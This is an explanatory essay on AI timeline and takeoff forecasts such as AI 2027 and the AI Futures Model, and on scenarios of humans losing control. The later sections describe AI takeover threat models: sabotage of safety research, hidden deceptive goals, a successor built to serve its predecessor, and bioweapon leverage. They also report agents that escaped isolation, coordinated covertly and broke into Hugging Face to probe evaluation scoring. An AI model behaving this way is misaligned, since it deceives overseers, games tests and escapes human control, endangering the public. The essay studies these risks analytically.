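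In 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique, and one of the main objections was to the curve's shape. Lifland accepted some of the criticism and changed the model, but disagreed that such forecasts have little value. He had already lengthened his estimates that May after other feedback, moving the time-horizon model's median from 2027 to 2029.

#### From tests to real work

In their second method, Lifland and Jurkovic tried to account for the difference between tests and real work. They first estimated that in 2026 AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored research engineering problems. They then listed the abilities such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each would take to develop at the 2024 pace of progress.

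Lifland's medians were 18 months for longer tasks, 7 for speed and cost, 6 for working without ready-made tests of success, and 3 for handling large codebases. With a few smaller items and an allowance for anything he had overlooked, they add up to about 42 months. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave medians totaling about 75 months. They allowed three times as long as Lifland for working without ready-made tests of success.

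This is better than ignoring the objection, but there is little data on most of the gaps. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a similar disagreement between Lifland and the founders of the startup Mechanize. Forecasters can agree on how fast test scores will rise and still expect full automation at very different times, because they disagree about what the scores represent.

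Lifland's overall median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 2033. The year in the story's title, 2027, was among the most likely single years, but none of them thought there was a more than 50% chance of a superhuman coder arriving by then.

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

The second forecast starts when the superhuman coder arrives, which the story sets in March 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided the path from there to superintelligence into three gaps. They estimated how long human researchers would need to cross each gap without AI's help or more computing power, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the research.

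#### One gap worked through

The first gap is between the superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher, which can do everything the best human researcher does, including choosing which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans would take to close this gap by considering what the coder might still lack.

| What the coder lacks | Probability | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
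| Nothing important | 15% | None |
| Training on research tasks, at no greater computing cost | 25% | 2 years |
| Training on research tasks, at a greater computing cost | 30% | About 5 years |
| Something that needs a scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 years |

They summarized this as a 15% chance of no time at all and otherwise a median of four years.

Next, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much the coder would speed up research. It would make coding about a hundred times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The benefit would come from using the company's chips better. Concentrating computing on the most valuable project could speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments and wasting less computing might each add a factor of 1.2 to 2, and running more elaborate experiments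 a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. They also applied a small penalty because all the coders would have the same blind spots. Multiplied together, these estimates give about 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods of estimating the speed-up from the superhuman researcher. First, they multiplied individual gains as before and got 417, which they rejected as too high. Second, they considered researchers who work 30 times as fast. Such researchers would have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated would cut their hourly progress to 22% of the normal rate, leaving a speed-up of about 7. They then allowed for the workers being more numerous and all as good as the company's best, but less varied, which raised the estimate to 26. Third, they adjusted the answers of five current and former employees of AI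 companies and got 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25.

The speed-up therefore rises from 5 to 25 while the AI crosses the gap. If it rises by the same percentage with each unit of progress, work that would take people *H* years takes

*H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*) years,

where *a* is the speed-up at the start and *b* the speed-up at the end. With *H* = 4, *a* = 5 and *b* = 25, the answer is 0.4 years, or just under five months. The first year's worth of human research takes two months and the fourth takes 18 days. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave a median of 0.3 years, a little lower because it includes the 15% chance that there is no gap.

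#### The whole path

The same formula gives the length of the other two gaps.

| Gap | Human-only time | Speed-up from AI | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |
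| Total | 118 years | | 10.3 months |

On a logarithmic scale, the gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and the best human researchers is twice the gap between those researchers and the company's median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years by assuming that people would need ten years of research to automate the median researcher and five more to match the best, which would increase cumulative research by half. To close the next gap, which is twice as large, cumulative research would have to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, or 19 more years.

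Almost all of the path's difficulty and almost all of the assumed speed-up lie in the last two gaps. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that people working without AI would need well over a century, so the forecast of about a year depends on very large multipliers. The path would take about five years instead of ten months if the speed-up stopped growing at 25 times, and nearly 24 years if it stayed at 5 times. Ten months and five years are both intermediate lengths, so the forecast supports a takeoff of months to years better than it supports one particular length.

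Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that Amdahl's law, by which the slow parts of a job limit its overall speed, applies only if the job stays the same. If running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI couldn't speed it up at all, an AI that chose experiments three times as informative could still triple the rate of progress. Their argument is right in principle, but the size of the effect is speculative. Their main evidence is a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that research would go about six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The forecast extends this pattern well beyond any human researcher.

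Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures also imply that returns to software research, *r*, are about 4, compared with the 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden used. They defend the higher figure by arguing that Davidson mostly measures how much less computing new algorithms need to reach old levels of performance. Some new algorithms reach levels that old ones could not reach with any amount of computing, and this gain is hard to measure.

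Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that their forecasts were very uncertain. Their 80% range for how long humans alone would take to close the last gap ran from 2.4 years to a million years. Their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced both forecasts with a single three-stage simulation, introduced in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

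The model's first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This is easier to achieve than a superhuman coder, which must outdo a workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast. The model still extends METR's trend, but it makes the time horizon depend on effective compute instead of the date. Spending on chips and staff can't keep growing at its recent pace into the 2030s, and when that growth slows, the time horizon should grow more slowly too.

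In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI's taste matches the best human researcher's. Lifland told AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast, because experiments need chips. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so a shortage of chips limits its benefit less.

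In the third stage, AI does all the research. If each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves the AI's taste enough to multiply its research output by 10<sup>*M*</sup>, and each gain takes 10<sup>*β*</sup> times as much research as the one before, then each gain takes 10<sup>*β* − *M*</sup> times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if *M* is greater than *β*. (This *β* is unrelated to the one in METR's curve.) This is the software feedback loop again, but driven by better judgement instead of more researchers.

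With Lifland's median estimates, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last, whereas in the *AI 2027* forecast each took about 30% less time. But the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in *AI 2027*. Superintelligence can still arrive without this acceleration, because the company in the new model can also keep adding chips.

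Most of the uncertainty comes from *M*. The group estimated it by asking people how much better the top researchers at AI companies are than the median ones, and by looking at how quickly AI had passed through the human range at other skills. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, essentially nobody had published measurements of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

#### Why coding automation moved later

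The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the time-horizon model of April 2025 did. The group calculated when each model predicted a superhuman coder would arrive if every input took Lifland's median value. With accelerating horizons, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
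| Slower growth in computing and staff | About 1 year |
| Including the computing that experiments need | About 1 year |
| Updated inputs, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year |

With steadily growing horizons, the old model had given September 2028, so the delay was only a little over three years.

The two years in the first row come mainly from correcting mistakes. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. The old code also contained a bug that overstated how much early AI would speed up research. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, an AI halfway to a superhuman coder should have made research 1.87 times as fast, but the code gave 3.06.

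Lifland's own forecasts had moved less because he had expected the first model to contain mistakes and allowed for them. Several newspapers overstated the change by comparing 2027, which had been the most likely year, with the new median dates. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually everything had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

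#### How long takeoff lasts

The new model also predicted a slower takeoff. The next table shows Lifland's probabilities for how long it would take to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. The last column includes his adjustments for factors the model leaves out.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
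| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years | 57% | 40% |

The AI Futures Project explains that Lifland shortened the slower takeoffs mainly because the model leaves out AI's ability to design better chips, build more of them or automate the wider economy. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that his median takeoff length was two years and that he saw about a 20% chance of a takeoff longer than ten.

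This takeoff begins when AI can replace programmers, which happens before AI reaches human-level ability at everything. Lifland's median estimate of the time between those two points was 1.25 years, although his median dates for them were about three years apart. The figures are consistent because both date forecasts include a small chance of very long delays, so the difference between the median dates need not equal the median wait.

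Kokotajlo trusted the model's estimate of how long takeoff would last less than its estimate of when coding would be automated. He expected little new evidence about takeoff within a year, and thought people disagreed more about how to model it than about the value of any input.

### The forecasts in 2026

The first revision partly reversed the delay. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had continued to grow at the faster rate with new models. Kokotajlo now estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5 for both. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

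That last change shows that the time horizon is only loosely connected to the milestone. Kokotajlo had already worried that METR would soon be unable to measure horizons, since longer tasks cost much more to create and time. By the middle of the year, AI Futures Project had added two other ways to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight.

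The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the required uplift is reached in spring 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody knows. The average answer in an internal Anthropic survey was 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower limit of 1.04, the bottom of the range he took from METR's second trial, would lengthen it to 44 months. The growth rate is also uncertain, as it comes partly from two surveys of Anthropic staff seven months apart, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first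 was the median for people selected as heavy users and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo allowed for some of this by using a slower growth rate than the surveys implied.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is modest evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

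The group also estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in its own story, *AI 2027*. In the survey the group used, public concern about AI had risen much less than the story predicted.

The takeoff model now includes the time needed to train each new AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. A second change makes them more likely, because a forthcoming study of research taste led Lifland to expect this skill to improve somewhat faster. In early results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research questions with checkable answers. The group also said that its forecasts assume developers go as fast as they technically can, so a government slowdown would delay the dates without proving the model wrong.

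### What surveys of researchers say

Larger groups of AI researchers have forecast slower progress. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked experts how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the medians were 10% within two years and 50% within thirty.

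Lifland gives a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder, which is far more aggressive than the surveys' estimates. Comparing the numbers directly understates the difference, because the surveys start counting from AI that can match people at everything or nearly everything. By then, AI should be able to do much more of the research than an automated coder could.

The surveys usefully include people who don't specialize in forecasting a takeoff, but their answers are not very stable. According to AI Futures Project, a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation. These answers are 69 years apart, though the two questions describe nearly the same ability. The 2014 and 2016 results also predate today's language models and agents. Those two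 surveys asked only about periods of two and thirty years, so much of the respondents' probability falls in between and could mean a takeoff of three years or of twenty-nine.

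## How written scenarios describe losing control over months or years

In Hanson's 2008 summary of the foom story, one AI goes from weak and unnoticed to dominating the world within a few weeks. Once the AI starts improving itself, people have almost nothing left to decide. Later writers whose scenarios lasted months or years had to explain what companies, governments and the public do during that time, and why they fail to stop the process.

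Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) replaced the single surprising AI with many useful ones spread through the economy. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) described events year by year, but ended before any takeover. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) described how a company's ordinary training methods could produce an AI that seizes power. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, follows such a takeover month by month and has two endings. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a story about avoiding a takeover.

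| Scenario | AI at the start | Time | Main actors | What people can see | Human decisions that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foom, in Hanson's summary | Weak and unnoticed | Weeks | One AI | Nothing until the end | Whether to build it |
| *What failure looks like* | Useful in many jobs | Probably years | The whole economy | Growing wealth, scattered failures | How far to depend on automation |
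| Cotra (2022) | Able to do most office and research work | No fixed schedule | One company and many copies of its AI | An AI that behaves well | How to train it, and whether to deploy it |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Better than the best programmers | Nine months to loss of control | One leading company and a Chinese rival | Ambiguous test results, then a leaked memo | A committee vote and a rejected treaty |
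| *AI 2040* | Close to automating AI research | A delay of ten years | The US, China and several companies | Nearly all AI research | An agreement to slow down |

### Losing control without a clear date

Christiano's first concern was that machine learning works best on goals people can measure. It is easier to train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. At first, people notice when the measure stops matching the real goal, and they correct it. As the economy grows more complicated, they need AI to make the corrections too, and they train that AI on another measurable goal. People do get richer for a while, so informed observers can disagree about whether anything is wrong. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano thought most people might never agree that things had gone wrong.

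He also worried that some AI systems would come to seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way to gain it. They would look harmless while people could still replace them. Eventually society would depend too heavily on automation to recover from a cascade of failures, which a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off. Or military leaders might give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignored it. The final loss of control could therefore be as sudden as in a foom, even if it had been building for years.

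Christiano expected smaller failures along the way, such as an automated company running off with its investors' money. But he worried that if people dealt with these well, they might never see a failure alarming enough to justify expensive precautions.

With a fast enough takeoff, he expected the same problems to arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. Cotra's story is set in such a laboratory, where a company trains a general-purpose AI by having people rate its work and corrects any bad behaviour they notice. The AI learns to do what earns high ratings, which sometimes differs from what the raters would want if they knew everything it had done. Copies of it then take over most research, and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Cotra assumed that companies would race each other and take no special precautions, so her story is a warning about that course rather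 than a forecast that every developer will follow it.

### Nine months in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, an American company called OpenBrain builds an AI in March 2027 that programs better than the best humans, and builds superintelligence by December. *AI 2027* says the year's progress could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

Competition affects the story from the start. In February, China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and China's leading company, DeepCent, stays within a few months of OpenBrain from then on. OpenBrain keeps its best AI for internal use, so the public's idea of what AI can do is months out of date.

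The main warnings come in September. OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, does better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to the model, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools for examining its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Both findings could have innocent explanations. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

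In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and institutions respond within weeks. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. The government sets up a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain. The committee hears the evidence but makes the wrong decision, voting 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

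OpenBrain then makes a few quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the American president thinks America is winning and refuses. By December, senior officials are talking to Agent-5 for hours a day. "AI 2027" describes that month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

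The AI doesn't kill anybody until mid-2030. In the two and a half years before then, it gives people new medicines and generous incomes. It also helps arrange a peace agreement between America and China, which the two countries' AIs have designed to benefit themselves. Safety researchers lose credibility with each month that passes without a disaster. People have plenty of time, but they can't use it to correct their mistake because their institutions now act on the AI's advice.

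"AI 2027" argues that its plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, which makes the persuasion easier to believe. It is more doubtful that officials would come to rely so heavily on a new AI within weeks of getting access to it, even after a public scandal over the previous one.

### Why the AI waits

In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI seizing badly defended computers across the internet. In AI 2027, Agent-4 instead stays inside OpenBrain, the company that built it. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast that the leading companies own most of the suitable chips, so an escaped AI would probably fall behind the AIs still working for them. Escaping might also alert people to the danger. If the AI stays, the company, and later the government, will give it more and more responsibility.

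The AI also has to wait until it no longer needs people. An AI that killed everybody while it still needed them to run the power stations and chip factories would not last long. Astral Codex Ten gives 2030 as the earliest date for a takeover in the story because much of the economy has to be automated first.

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) describes a quicker takeover. As Lifland recalled it, the AI releases a biological weapon and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. The survivors then do the work that robots can't yet do. But the AI has to reveal its hostility while it still depends on people. Lifland thought escape made most sense for an AI that couldn't pass its goals on to its successor, since it would lose its position either way.

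The number of competitors also matters. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a clear lead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when its team started writing in early 2024. The team had begun to doubt this by publication, but changing the lead would have meant rewriting much of the story. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. In that version, according to Lifland, an AI arranges for China to steal it.

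More competitors would make it harder for one company to gain power over everyone else, and they could use their own AIs to look for escaped AIs. But they would also leave each other less time for safety work. A company with a one-month lead can't pause for three months without falling behind, unless its rivals pause too.

### The same vote with the opposite result

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in dozens of outside researchers. They question isolated copies about their past research and get contradictory answers, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement speeds up research 20-fold rather than 70-fold, but people can follow its reasoning.

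OpenBrain loses its lead over China because of the change. The American government responds by giving OpenBrain other American companies' chips, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a treaty but reach no agreement. By January 2028, researchers have built an AI with the goals they intended.

They succeed largely because the problem turns out to be solvable in about three months. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors had also tried to write a good ending in which solving it took longer, but couldn't make the politics realistic. The failed attempt shows how much the good ending depends on safety research being fairly easy. Lifland and his coauthors say they prefer slowing down to racing, but do not recommend this version of a slowdown.

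### Buying ten years

*AI 2040* shows how governments might get more time. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the American government realizes after several alarming advances that it can't control AI while it is racing China. China is losing the race, so it accepts a deal that enforces a tie. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. In the mid-2030s they halt AI progress at about the level of the best human experts. They then use billions of copies of these AIs, under heavy guard, to work out how to make a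 superintelligence safe.

Waiting has risks too. Arms control treaties often collapse, and better chips would make secret projects easier. The group estimates that a country using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed could reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. If the deal failed after years of building data centers, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that governments should therefore arrange to destroy the new data centers if the deal breaks down.

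The story assumes that American leaders make only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests, including by trying to evade the rules. The group puts the chance of something like this plan happening at 5–20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI safety with China policy by 2028, and thought the government might take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out.

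Timing is another difficulty for a deal. Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring data centers to take one to two years to prepare. In *AI 2027*, the last chance to stop Agent-4 comes only about three months after the first signs that it is working against OpenBrain. If takeoff went that fast, governments would have to start preparing for a deal long before they saw such signs.

### Warnings and responses in 2026

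Stories in which people survive usually depend on a warning that arrives early enough for institutions to act. The events of 2026 partly tested that assumption.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scoring worked.

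On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). A second, broader pause followed when a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

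California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times covered the suit in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

A serious warning therefore came while people could still control the systems involved, and the company responded within weeks, which is better than the foom story would suggest. But the two pauses together lasted less than a month, and the first did not prevent the failure that led to the second. The lawsuit came four months after the break-in. In *AI 2027*, the same delay after the September warnings would last until January 2028, just after people lose their last chance to keep control.

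The break-in was also unusually easy to recognize as a failure, because the agents had attacked another organization. The warnings about Agent-4 are ambiguous, and it keeps doing useful work. When Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why developers couldn't keep learning from incidents like the one at Hugging Face, he said that an AI that understood its situation might hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Developers would then learn only from the failures they could see. He also expected developers to have to stop and redo their work several times on the way to superintelligence, which would probably take more than a year in total. The 2026 incidents can't show whether he is right about hidden failures.

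In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, researchers expose Agent-4 by keeping its copies from communicating. OpenAI's agents cast some doubt on that ending, because they were also supposed to be isolated and found a way to work together. OpenAI has since strengthened its containment, partly by having its strongest models test it continually. This should reveal ordinary weaknesses, but it is less reassuring if the models might have a reason to leave some unreported.

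### Detail and probability

Every detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely. If a story contains ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe would be "highly unlikely". Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10–20% chance to the particular kind of goals that the AI in *AI 2027* develops.

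Lifland also warned against making a story too ordinary by choosing the most likely event at every step. If a major shock has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer using this method would never include one, although the chance of at least one in three years is about two-thirds.

A detailed scenario is much easier to criticize than a general claim that AI might take over. A reader of *AI 2027* can reject the committee's vote or the speed at which officials come to trust Agent-5, and then ask how the rest of the story would change. *AI 2027* involved about 25 tabletop exercises, which required working out what each participant would do, and it offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

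Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario shows that detailed predictions can also succeed. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted AIs that reason in written steps, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. *AI 2027* acknowledges that he got many other things wrong. His record is good evidence that he can anticipate how AI technology develops over a few years, but weaker evidence that he can anticipate how governments would handle a crisis or what a superhuman AI would do. *AI 2027* compares predicting a superhuman AI's actions to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

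A scenario also can't support the assumptions it starts from. The story shows how an AI with the wrong goals could gain power, but it gives no independent reason to think that developers will build one. When asked why the team had given the AI the wrong goals, Lifland said it was probably because most of them already expected this. He was unsure himself how likely developers were to get an AI's goals right.

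Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI risk, worried that people would remember the danger Christiano described as the main or only one. He listed others, such as AI-run companies merging until one AI controls a whole country's economy. Christiano replied that he wanted to describe failure under fairly normal conditions, so that people could separate doubts about whether any risk exists from doubts about things that would make it worse, such as war or a fast takeoff.

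Shulman had nearly the opposite complaint, that Christiano's wording led readers to imagine a takeover without violence. He cited a Vox article that described the first part of the story as human irrelevance rather than extinction. He thought AI systems in these scenarios would end up controlling robot armies that people couldn't defeat.

Writing several scenarios can keep readers from fixing on a single story. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research leads to rapid progress and whether one actor dominates. Readers are unlikely to mistake all ten endings for forecasts, but the number of endings of a given kind doesn't indicate how probable that kind is.
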